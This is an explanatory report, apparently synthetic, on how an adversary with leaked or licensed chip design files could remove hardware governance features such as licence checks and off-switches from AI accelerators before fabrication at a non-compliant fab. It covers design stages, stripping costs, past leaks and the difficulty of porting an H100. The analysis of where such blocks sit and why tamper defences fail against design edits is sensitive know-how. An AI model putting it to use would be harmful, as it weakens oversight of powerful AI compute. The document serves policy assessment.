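# Stripping governance features from AI chip designs before fabrication elsewhere

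## Governance features, chip designs and the meaning of stripping

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations behind modern AI systems. One example is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with about 80 billion transistors. Only a few firms can design such chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so governments use control over the chips, mostly through export controls, to influence who develops powerful AI. Some researchers want to build part of that control into the chip itself, and have proposed circuits that would report where a chip is, measure how much work it does, or stop it when a permission expires. A governance feature is any function that lets an outside party verify, meter, license or stop a chip's use, and a governance block is the circuit that carries out that function.

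Stripping means removing or disabling a governance feature in the chip's design before anyone makes the masks (the patterned plates from which a factory prints the chip). Every chip made from those masks then lacks the feature. Anyone who wants to do this must get the design files through theft, a leak or a licence. They also need a non-participating fab, a chip factory that isn't bound by the mandate or ignores it.

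### What governance features do

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where a regulator wanted one, its operating licence were up to date. Commercial products already used much of this technology for other purposes. Apple, for instance, uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone.

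Proposals since then fall roughly into four kinds. One is a location check, which relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run over several years.

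Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own condition, such as which firmware it is running. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture, the chip starts up only with firmware that carries a valid signature, and a separate processor can verify its reports. However, Nvidia designed these functions to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip against an owner with laboratory tools.

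Metering means counting a chip's operations so that a regulator could tell how much computing it has done or cap the total. The H100 contains counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against anyone who wants to cheat. A more ambitious proposal, flexHEG, would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data.

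Licensing makes a chip's operation depend on permission that an outside party must renew. In one version, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip whose licence has lapsed falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. An off-switch uses the same mechanism but stops the chip altogether.

Ansari, who works in computing and engineering at the University of Chester, sorted 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. Many, such as billing records, customer identity checks and data centre inspections, are not part of the chip, so nobody could strip them from its design. Ansari rated the mechanisms that would depend on the chip as follows.

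| Feature | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location check by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that builds on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch or hardware-enforced licence | Requires R&D |
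| Limits on chip-to-chip networking, in the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that engineers could build the feature without new fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. These are one author's judgements from published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The judgements agree with an older CNAS estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden chips against physical attack. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another four years before enough chips in use would have the features.

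The location check has progressed fastest. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland, who reported the announcement, noted that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Because Fleet Intelligence is software, someone who copied the chip's design would not need to strip it out and would just not install it. Stripping matters only if a circuit in the chip enforces the rule, for instance by preventing the chip from starting without approved firmware.

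### What the law requires

No US statute required a governance block in early December 2026. The closest was the Chip Security Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips. It would direct the Department of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. The Senate bill defined this as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", so hardware would be only one way to comply.

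Later drafts made the non-hardware options explicit. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June for the annual defence bill, lists periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, attestations by a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks through software or firmware. It also allows other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce judges good enough. Commerce would have one year from enactment to impose the requirement.

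The same draft does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to companies that fabricate chips but do not design them. Even a fab that fully complied with US law would therefore have no duty to look for missing features in chips it makes from someone else's files.

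A hardware requirement could still come later. Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms, and how well they resist tampering, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. Each assessment must estimate the cost of disabling or circumventing the mechanisms at scale, which is close to the question that stripping raises. The Secretary "may" then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of completing the assessment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculated from the committee's similar text that this could take about four years from enactment. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the figure is just the sum of the two two-year periods.

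The bill has had little open opposition in Congress. It cleared committee on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and lawmakers were still circulating revised wording that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland's sources expected that package within days and said the bill had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, although Congress has passed a defence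 bill every year for half a century.

The bill looked likely to become law, but exporters could meet its requirements with software and audits. A mandated hardware block is still a proposal.

### From source text to packaged chip

Knowing what form such a block takes at each stage of a chip's design helps in judging how hard it would be to strip. The off-switch proposed by the researcher James Petrie, as Ansari describes it, is a convenient example because it is small and its parts are known. To check a licence, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a message containing that number with a private key that only the authority holds. The block then verifies the signature against a public key stored in the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. A valid signature tops up an allowance, which runs down as the chip computes. When the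 allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts some logic that the chip needs.

Each block takes about 9,000 logic gates, or some 40,000 transistors, which is one two-millionth of the transistors in an H100. Petrie's full design would scatter thousands of these blocks across the chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of the transistors.

Engineers write a digital chip's logic, including the licence checker, as text in a hardware description language. They work at register-transfer level (RTL), which means they state which values the circuit stores and how those values change at each tick of the clock. In RTL the licence checker is probably a named module with a list of inputs and outputs, including the line that enables or disables the neighbouring logic. There may be comments, and the design team will have written tests for it. An engineer from another company could read the module and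 understand what it is for.

Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of cells designed for one manufacturing process. The software also merges and rearranges logic to make the result smaller or faster. The licence checker is now about 9,000 entries in a very long list. Some of the original names may survive, depending on the engineers' settings, but the netlist doesn't record what the gates are for.

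The next stage is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Engineers use software to place each gate, route the wires between gates, distribute the clock signal and power, and check that every signal arrives in time. They follow the rules in the process design kit, a set of files that a fab supplies so that designs will fit its process. A finished layout is therefore specific to one fab's process, and moving it to another (porting) means redoing much of this work. In the layout, the licence checker is a patch of shapes on the lowest layers, with its wiring on several layers above that also carry the wiring of neighbouring circuits.

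When the layout passes its final checks, the design company sends it to the fab, and a mask maker turns each layer into one or more masks. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. The fab prints the layers onto silicon wafers one after another, tests the wafers, cuts them into dies and packages each die, usually alongside its memory. Changing the circuit once the masks exist means paying for new ones, in a second round that the industry calls a respin.

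A finished chip can contain keys that are not in the masks. Petrie's design stores its public key in a read-only memory whose contents are part of the layout, so anyone who copies the layout also copies the key. Nvidia fuses different keys onto each H100 during manufacture. A chip made from a copied design would lack those keys and could not pass an attestation check as a genuine Nvidia product, though this matters little to an owner who never intends to submit to such a check.

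### Why a change to the design differs from tampering with a chip

Most writing on the security of governance features concerns people who already have the finished chip. Ansari divides them into three tiers. Commercial actors, who want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty, mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and in the logic that validates licences. Well-resourced groups outside government can also use some physical methods, such as disturbing the chip's voltage at a chosen moment or inferring a secret from its power use. States have failure-analysis laboratories, where specialists can open the chip's package and alter individual connections with a focused ion beam.

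Even the laboratory methods "do not scale", in Ansari's words, because someone has to repeat the work on each chip and a useful AI cluster has thousands. Ansari thinks the more serious threat is that states could compromise the supply chain, with a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage spreading through an entire production run.

Ansari describes there a hidden addition to a legitimate manufacturer's chips. Stripping removes features instead, and the attacker controls the production run from the start. But the economics are the same, since the attacker pays for one change and gets it in every chip.

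Suppose an attacker wants *N* chips. Tampering with finished chips to defeat the feature costs *t* per chip, or *t* × *N* in total, while stripping the feature from the design costs *R* however many chips are made. Stripping is therefore cheaper when *N* is larger than *R*/*t*. With invented figures of $2,000 for *t* and $10 million for *R*, stripping is cheaper for orders above 5,000 chips, and for an order of 100,000 it adds $100 to the cost of each chip.

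The comparison leaves out the large cost of obtaining the chips themselves. A tamperer has to buy or smuggle finished accelerators, while a stripper has to manufacture them at a willing and capable fab. The stripper would bear most of that manufacturing expense even if the design had never contained a governance feature, so *R* should count only what removal adds to the cost of making a copy. If that added cost is small relative to the rest, the feature does little to deter anyone who can make the copy.

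Some attacks on finished chips do scale. If the licence-checking logic has a flaw that software can exploit, the person who finds it can share the method, and *t* falls close to zero for everybody else. Mistakes in stripping are also more damaging than mistakes in tampering, because an error in the edited design goes into every chip, whereas a botched physical edit ruins only one. The design error may not show up until the first wafers come back, and the attacker then pays for a respin and loses months. Any realistic figure for *R* has to include the testing needed to avoid this.

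Defences against tampering with a finished chip are also less useful against someone who can edit the design. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for Petrie's block once engineers had added protection against voltage disturbance and power analysis. That criticism is fair if the opponent has a finished chip, but such protection does nothing against someone who deletes the block before manufacture. Similarly, scattering thousands of copies of the block across the chip multiplies the work of someone using an ion beam, but adds much less work for someone editing the RTL, where the copies may all come from a single module.

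Tamper evidence has the same limitation. Since perfect resistance to tampering by a state is unrealistic, Ansari proposes that an attack should at least leave traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. A stripped chip has no such traces, because nobody has tampered with it since it left the fab. If inspectors got access to the chip, they could still notice that it was missing from a chip registry, or cut it open and compare it with the genuine design.

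The figure to estimate for a given design is *R*, which depends first on whether the attacker has the RTL, the netlist or only the layout.

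## Which version of the design has escaped

An adversary could hold a chip design in five forms. The most useful is the complete RTL with its test suite, the programs engineers run to check that the chip behaves as intended. An adversary might instead have the RTL without the tests, or only a netlist or a layout. Someone with no design files can still buy finished chips and try to work out the circuit from images of them.

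| Holding | Who normally has it | What the holder can read from it | What the holder still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL with test suite | The designer, and occasionally a close partner or a licensee with broad rights | What each block does, how it connects to the rest, and whether an edited version still works | A layout for the fab that will make the chip |
| RTL alone | Some licensees, and design-service firms that start work from RTL | What each block does and how it connects to the rest | A ready way to check an edit, and a layout |
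| Netlist | Design-service firms, companies that combine blocks from several suppliers, some foundries | Every gate and connection | The purpose of the gates, most of the names, the tests, and a layout |
| Layout | The foundry, its mask maker, and any firm that did the physical design | The shape and position of every transistor and wire, from which software can extract a netlist | Everything that a netlist lacks, and a fit with any other fab's process |
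| Finished chips | Any customer | How the chip behaves, and its structure wherever the holder manages to image it | Design files of any kind |

A design-service firm turns another company's RTL or netlist into a layout. Even the designer's own files may have gaps, because designers often buy blocks such as memory interfaces from specialist suppliers, who may deliver them only as finished layout for one fab's process.

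Stripping governance features is much easier for an adversary who has the test suite. Deleting a module from RTL, like any edit to a large chip design, tends to break things in unexpected places. An adversary with the suite can run it after the edit to see what fails, instead of having to write new tests for a chip that other people designed.

### Netlists, layouts and finished chips

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) point out in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* that gate-level netlists circulate among foundries and companies that integrate other firms' blocks. A netlist could therefore escape without anyone breaking into the designer's network. They also note that a netlist is enough to clone a circuit. The clone would include the governance block, however, and someone who wants to strip that block has to understand at least part of the netlist, which copying doesn't require.

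Even a simple counter, which takes one line of RTL, becomes a chain of anonymous gates in a netlist. This is why Efe and colleagues treat readable RTL as what an attacker needs to change a design. However, their experiments in recovering RTL from small netlists suggest that having only the netlist is becoming less of a disadvantage.

A layout is the last step before masks, but it is awkward to strip and fabricate elsewhere because it fits only one fab's process. For a leading accelerator, that fab probably observes the mandate, so the adversary cannot simply place an order there. Most adversaries would therefore use a stolen layout mainly to extract a netlist, though it would also give them some useful hints about how the original engineers arranged the chip. An adversary inside the original foundry, however, could alter the layout and use the same process.

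Finished chips are the easiest version of the design to get, but the hardest to use. The traditional way to recover a circuit is to remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each in an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. X-ray ptychography is less destructive. It passes a focused X-ray beam through many overlapping spots on the sample, and a computer reconstructs the internal structure from how the X-rays scatter.

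In 2019 a team from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and the University of Southern California used a version of this method on a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, and resolved details of about 19 nanometres without removing the layers. By 2024 a group led from the same institute had reached about 4 nanometres on a piece of a modern commercial chip, which is fine enough to make out individual wires and parts of transistors. Neither team reconstructed a whole chip. Their images covered far less than a square millimetre, while an H100 measures about 800 square millimetres, and the work needed a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays). Even with perfect images, the adversary would still have to extract and interpret a netlist, so imaging adds a difficult step before work on a form of the design that is already hard to edit.

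A working chip is more useful to an adversary who also has a netlist, because they can compare an edited design's behaviour with the chip's. This partly makes up for a missing test suite.

### Stolen and leaked files

A thief rarely gets a complete copy of any of these holdings, because the theft is limited to what one account or one employee could reach. The thief also can't ask the designer to explain the files. If the files then leak to the public, many more people can use them, but the designer also finds out what has escaped.

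The theft of graphics files from AMD shows how hard it can be to establish what a thief has. Someone contacted AMD in December 2019 and later posted some of the files on GitHub. PC Gamer's *Stolen AMD graphics files are being ransomed* reports that AMD had them removed in March 2020. AMD called them "test files" for some of its current and future products. SiliconANGLE's *Internal AMD source files surface online after data breach* (2020) relayed press reports of chip blueprints in five repositories, but TechPowerUp described mostly source code for drivers or firmware, software that would be of little use in manufacturing.

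Two years later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a fourth account in *Nvidia Hacked*. It reported that the thief had files for a graphics chip called Navi 21, written in Verilog, a common language for RTL, and demanded $100 million, but that the files were incomplete and "gibberish". AMD said that the thief also held files that had not appeared online, and that none of the stolen material was core to the competitiveness or security of its products. AMD had a reason to understate the theft's importance, and the thief had a reason to exaggerate it to get the money. On the public evidence, the thief had at most a fragment of the RTL.

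The February 2022 breach at Nvidia was larger and more relevant, because some of the stolen files concerned the H100's chip generation. The attackers were Lapsus$, a loose group with several teenage members. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the group claimed to have stolen 1 terabyte of data and that it released about 150 gigabytes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* reported at the time that Nvidia had confirmed the theft of some proprietary information.

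According to SemiAnalysis, the files released by early March included source code for Nvidia's drivers, architecture configuration files for the coming Hopper and Lovelace chips, and Nvidia's testing and simulation material. The H100 is a Hopper chip. A competitor would learn a good deal from such files about how Nvidia had organised the chip and weighed design choices. But the files are not RTL, and the simulation files may have modelled the architecture in too little detail to check an edited circuit.

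Lapsus$ also threatened to release a 250-gigabyte hardware folder, which it said contained Verilog and full details of Falcon, Nvidia's control and security processor. If so, the folder would have been close to the best holding in the table and covered the part of the chip where one might expect to find firmware checks. SemiAnalysis called the threatened release a potential national security disaster, but said the Verilog might be encrypted. IndustryWeek reported that an early release of almost 20 gigabytes contained what Lapsus$ described as confidential data on Falcon.

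The whole folder probably never became public, since the total release of about 150 gigabytes is smaller than the folder alone, unless the group compressed the files heavily. It is unclear where the remaining 850 gigabytes or so went. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was not aware of Lapsus$ selling stolen data. That is some reassurance, but the FBI might not have noticed a private sale of a chip design to a state. Anyone assessing the H100 would have to treat its RTL as possibly stolen, with no good way to estimate the probability.

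Part of the Nvidia case involved a feature that restricted what a chip could do. In February 2021 Nvidia introduced a limiter that halved the speed at which one of its gaming processors could mine popular cryptocurrencies, and it later extended the limiter to all its gaming processors. Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove it. SemiAnalysis reports that the group also used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limiter, offered it for $10, and then raised the price to $1 million. The Board recorded the $1 million offer, along with a demand for a share of the proceeds, but could not establish whether anyone paid. It is also unclear whether the driver worked as advertised. The group tried to remove the limiter with software for chips people already owned, which did not require a fab.

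The attackers also released two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which other people used to make malware look legitimate. An assessor should ask about keys as well as design files, because a thief with the private key that authorises a chip's licences could issue valid licences and would have no reason to strip anything.

Two more recent cases concern Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, while in talks with one Chinese technology company and founding another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the pages as detailed information on the architecture and functions of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its AI accelerators), on its graphics processor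 systems, on a network card, and on the software that runs thousands of chips together. Tom's Hardware reports that they also included low-level specifications and internal instruction sets.

Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Neither account mentions RTL, a netlist or a layout. A team with his documents would have a much better idea of what to build, but would still have to do the design work. The documents would be more useful to somebody who already had a netlist, who could use them to help work out what groups of gates were for.

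The other Google case is more relevant to governance features because it concerns processor security. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identified the Google product as Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones and a different chip from Ding's despite the similar name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes charges involving hundreds of files, including secrets about processor security and cryptography. Prosecutors also allege that two of the defendants photographed hundreds of computer screens to avoid detection and opened some of the material in Iran. These are allegations, and the Department does not name a complete design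 among the files.

Photographing screens is a slow way to steal a whole chip design, which runs to a very large number of files, but it works well for the description of one small block. To strip out the licence checker, someone who already had the netlist or RTL might need little more than a few pages on where it sits and which signals it controls. Companies that guard only their bulk design files could miss the theft of those pages.

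The case over 2-nanometre technology at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, concerned manufacturing secrets rather than chip designs. Taiwanese prosecutors alleged that a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, repeatedly asked two other people for TSMC's secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Tokyo Electron then allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines and win TSMC's business, according to Taipei Times (2026). WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* reports that in April 2026 a court sentenced one former Tokyo Electron employee to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six years, and fined the company about $4.8 million. Process secrets could help a non-participating fab improve its manufacturing and, in principle, print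 layouts meant for someone else's process, but they would not help anyone find a governance block.

Nobody has publicly linked any of these five cases to a manufactured copy. This is only weak evidence about what a thief with full RTL could do, because most of the confirmed material was not enough to make a copy. A state that did make chips from a stolen design would also have good reason to keep quiet about where the design came from.

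### The AMD and Hygon licence

A licensee is better placed than a thief to remove governance features, because it may receive documentation and engineering support with the design and may have the right to modify it. The nearest precedent for stripping is AMD's 2016 licence of its first-generation Zen processor design to Chinese joint ventures, which produced server and desktop processors called Dhyana. These differed from AMD's own chips in their security functions, among other things.

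The arrangement kept the most valuable files away from the Chinese side, at least at first. AMD licensed the design to HMC, a joint venture in which AMD held 51%. According to *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020), HMC then sent a second company, Hygon, only the floorplans (maps of where the main blocks sit on the chip) and not the RTL (the code that describes the chip's logic). Hygon proposed changes, and AMD engineers at HMC approved or rejected them. HMC ordered the finished silicon from a foundry and sold it to Hygon, which packaged the chips.

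The Register's *I think I'm a clone now* (2018) gives Hygon a somewhat larger role. In that account, Hygon designed the input and output circuits, power control and other electronics around the Zen cores, and the structure let AMD keep tight control of the cores. Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen* reports AMD's position that it let its Chinese partners design their own chips rather than selling them its final designs. The descriptions agree that Hygon could influence the chip without having free access to the cores' RTL.

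AMD's server processors can encrypt the memory of each virtual machine so that other users of the same server cannot read it. On AMD's chips, this feature relies on widely used international algorithms such as RSA and AES, but updates to the Linux operating system showed that Hygon's licensed chips used the Chinese equivalents SM2, SM3 and SM4. Cutress and Wilson also tested two Hygon systems and found that neither supported the special instructions that make AES fast on AMD's chips. They concluded that the partners had replaced the cryptography engines.

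The evidence does not quite establish that the circuits in Hygon's chips differ from those in AMD's. According to the notes with the Linux updates, the Chinese algorithms also ran successfully on AMD's own server processors, which would be odd if they depended on new circuits in Hygon's. Tom's Hardware reported that Linux developers had listed identification numbers as the only difference between the two product lines. The missing AES instructions might be absent from the silicon or merely switched off. Cutress and Wilson suspected that another group of instructions, which the chips reported as supported but disabled, had merely been switched off. They asked AMD several times what had changed, but AMD would not tell them.

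Some of the other differences probably came from AMD. The Hygon chips ran many common arithmetic and logic instructions at half the usual rate or a little better, and Cutress and Wilson think AMD slowed these instructions to satisfy US export rules. They also found that one instruction for generating random numbers took ten times as long on Hygon's server chip, and suggested somebody might have altered it deliberately. But they measured the same delay on some of AMD's own laptop and desktop chips, so it may have nothing to do with Hygon.

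The case therefore shows that the licensed processors had different security functions, but not whether anyone edited the circuits to make them different. It also differs from stripping because AMD's engineers were there to help and could refuse a change. The first chips reached the Chinese market in 2018, about two years after the deal, so all the changes together took at most about two years. An adversary without the designer's cooperation would probably need more time for a comparable edit.

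The division of work that The Register describes affects where a governance block should go. If a licensee redesigns everything around the cores, it can remove a block placed in that surrounding area, but it could not remove one inside the cores as long as the licensor did not share the core RTL.

That condition may not hold for long. In 2019 the US government put members of the joint venture on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations, and AMD stopped providing support. Cutress and Wilson considered the project dead. But when Hygon sold shares to the public in 2022, it told investors that it had developed its later products and technology by itself after AMD withdrew (China Securities Journal, 2022). It reported revenue of about 2.3 billion yuan for 2021 and its first annual profit. It also said that it was still complying with the licence and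 that nothing had yet restricted its use of AMD's technology.

This is the company's own account, and it appears in a list of risks, where a company has some incentive to be accurate. It is hard to reconcile with a team that had only seen floorplans. Either Hygon learned enough from the partnership to design much of a processor itself, or it gained deeper access to the design than the original arrangement allowed. An assessor who relies on the terms of a licence could therefore underestimate what the licensee has several years later.

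## What it costs to make a copied accelerator at another fab

Someone who copies a chip and leaves its governance block intact still has to adapt the design to a different manufacturing process, pay for new masks, and find a fab able and willing to make it. An assessor needs to know these costs to exclude them from *R*, the added cost of stripping.

### Why a layout cannot move between fabs

The rules that a layout must follow, such as how narrow a wire can be and how far apart transistors must sit, differ even between processes of the same generation. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged that the N+2 process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre process of 2018. But SMIC chose different spacings between features, so a TSMC layout would break its rules all over the chip. (Labels such as "7-nanometre"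 now name a generation of technology and don't measure any part of the chip.)

The H100 is even further from what SMIC can print. TSMC makes it on its 4N process, part of its 5-nanometre generation, and prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up its finest layers in several exposures. It couldn't use TSMC's EUV masks, because they reflect light and DUV machines need masks that let light through.

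The copier therefore has to port the design, which involves the following work.

| Part of the job | What the copier has to do |
|---|---|
| Standard cells (the library of ready-drawn logic gates) | Replace every gate with one from the new fab's library, where sizes, speeds and power use all differ |
| On-chip memory | Generate new memory blocks, and adjust the logic around them if the new fab's blocks come in different sizes |
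| High-speed links and memory interfaces | Redesign these circuits or buy equivalents, because they depend on the electrical behaviour of one process |
| Placement and routing | Position all the gates again and draw the wires between them |
| Timing | Check that every signal still arrives in time at all expected temperatures and voltages, and fix those that don't |
| Power | Design a new supply grid, and check for hot spots and drops in voltage |
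| Manufacturing test | Put back the circuits that help the fab find defective chips, and generate new test patterns |
| Masks | Order a complete new set |

Software largely automates gate selection, placement and routing, but engineers have to guide it through many rounds. A copier with the RTL can have the software choose gates from the new library and restructure the logic to suit them. A copier with only a netlist can replace each gate with an equivalent from the new library, but has less room to adjust the design if the new gates are slower.

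The high-speed links are probably the hardest part. The H100 has 18 links to other processors, and each pair of wires in them carries about 100 gigabits per second (NVIDIA, 2022). These circuits are partly analogue, so software cannot simply translate them to the new fab's process. If the original designer bought them as finished layout from a supplier, the stolen files contain no source to port. The copier would have to design new links, buy some from a supplier that serves the new fab, or settle for slower ones. A copy with slower links would still work, but it would be less useful in the large clusters that train AI models.

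Timing and power limit the copy's speed. Nvidia credits the 4N process with allowing a faster clock and more performance per watt than the 7-nanometre process it used for the H100's predecessor, the A100. A copier who uses a 7-nanometre process loses at least part of both gains. The simplest remedy is to run the copy more slowly. There is little room to increase power, since the H100 already draws up to 700 watts. Engineers could also break long calculations into more steps, but they would have to change the RTL and test it again.

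### Why the H100 would not fit

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, and the A100 has 54.2 billion on 826. That is about 98 million transistors per square millimetre for the H100 and 66 million for the A100. At the A100's density, the H100 would need

826 mm² × (80 ÷ 54.2) ≈ 1,220 mm².

The ported H100 would be about 42% too big for any standard lithography machine to print in one exposure. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* explains that the machine projects a mask pattern of 104 by 132 millimetres onto the wafer at a quarter of its width and height. One exposure therefore covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*, gives the same dimensions as the industry standard for EUV.

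This calculation is rough because logic, memory and analogue circuits shrink by different amounts between processes, and the A100's density reflects Nvidia's design choices as well as TSMC's process. A copier who accepted a slower chip might be able to pack its transistors more tightly.

SMIC has also improved since N+2. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newer N+3 process. Transistor density had increased further, but Lee still places N+3 in the 7-nanometre class. Patel and colleagues had expected N+3 to be a 5-nanometre process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, so progress seems to have been slower than they forecast. An H100 needs about 93 million per square millimetre to fit in one exposure. Large accelerators and phone chips don't reach the same density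 on the same process, so the teardown doesn't show whether N+3 is dense enough for an H100.

If the chip doesn't fit, the copier can shrink the design. The full H100 die contains 144 main computing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Cutting everything in proportion to fit 858 square millimetres would leave about 100, close to the 108 in an A100. Nvidia says each of the H100's units does twice the work of an A100's at the same clock speed, so the reduced copy could still be considerably better than the A100.

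The copier can instead split the design across two dies in one package. SemiAnalysis allows about 8% extra silicon for the connection in a hypothetical two-die chip. At that rate, a copied H100 would need two dies of about 660 square millimetres each. The H100's cache is already divided into partitions that serve nearby computing units, which might offer a convenient place to cut. But the copier would have to design a very fast link between the dies, and would need two mask sets unless the halves were identical.

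Both options require a team that can change the large-scale structure of someone else's chip and check that it still works. This is a much bigger change than deleting one small block. A netlist is also less useful for this work, because the team would have to understand much of it before deciding where to cut.

An A100 would be easier to copy than an H100. It already fits in one exposure at 7-nanometre density, so a copier could port it to SMIC without changing its structure. But a future mandate would apply to chips newer than the H100, which mostly use denser processes, so the mismatch with SMIC's process would be larger. An assessor should find out early which process a design was made for and how big its dies are.

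### Masks, first silicon and respins

A 5-nanometre chip needs about a dozen EUV masks and a few dozen DUV masks, according to SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has more than 60 lithography layers, so anyone copying a chip there should expect to order roughly 60 masks. Both counts come from industry analysts, but rough figures are enough here.

Prices are much less certain because fabs negotiate them privately. As a rule of thumb, people in the industry commonly put a full mask set for such a chip in the tens of millions of dollars and a whole new design in the hundreds of millions. The design figure is especially hard to apply to a copy because it usually includes architecture, RTL and software that the copier already has, and leaves out the work of understanding another company's files. An assessor could get a better number by asking a design-service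 firm to estimate the port.

The evidence is better on how often new chips need a respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents on custom chip projects reported "first-silicon success", meaning that the first chips back from the fab were good enough to go into production without a respin. That was down from 14.4% in 2024. The same survey series found 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*.

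The long decline is somewhat uncertain because some of the drop between 2022 and 2024 may reflect different people answering the survey. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* describes how the survey found respondents through industry mailing lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way, so the fall to 5% is easier to trust, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

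Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) included 320 people working on custom chips. Five per cent of them is about 16 people, so random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Siemens also sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits when customers worry about failures. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher than five per cent before a copier could sensibly plan for no respin.

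A copier's odds differ from those of the survey's respondents. The original designers have already found and fixed most of the logic errors in a production chip, and Siemens lists such errors as a major cause of respins. But Siemens also lists power, clocking and timing, which porting changes most. The copier may also lack the original test suite. Even a good suite would leave some risk. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a finished chip can fail when its blocks interact, even if every block passed its own checks.

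A copier who doesn't intend to sell the chips can also tolerate faults that a commercial company would fix. If the first chips work at a lower clock speed, or with one feature switched off, the copier may use them anyway. The 5% figure therefore probably understates the chance of getting usable chips on the first attempt.

A respin takes months. The copier has to diagnose the fault, fix the design, check it again and get new masks before the fab can start processing wafers, which SemiAnalysis says takes about 10 weeks for a 5-nanometre chip. SMIC's extra exposures could make the processing slower. If the fault is only in the wiring, engineers can sometimes save time and money by replacing only the masks for the upper layers and using part-finished wafers they kept back.

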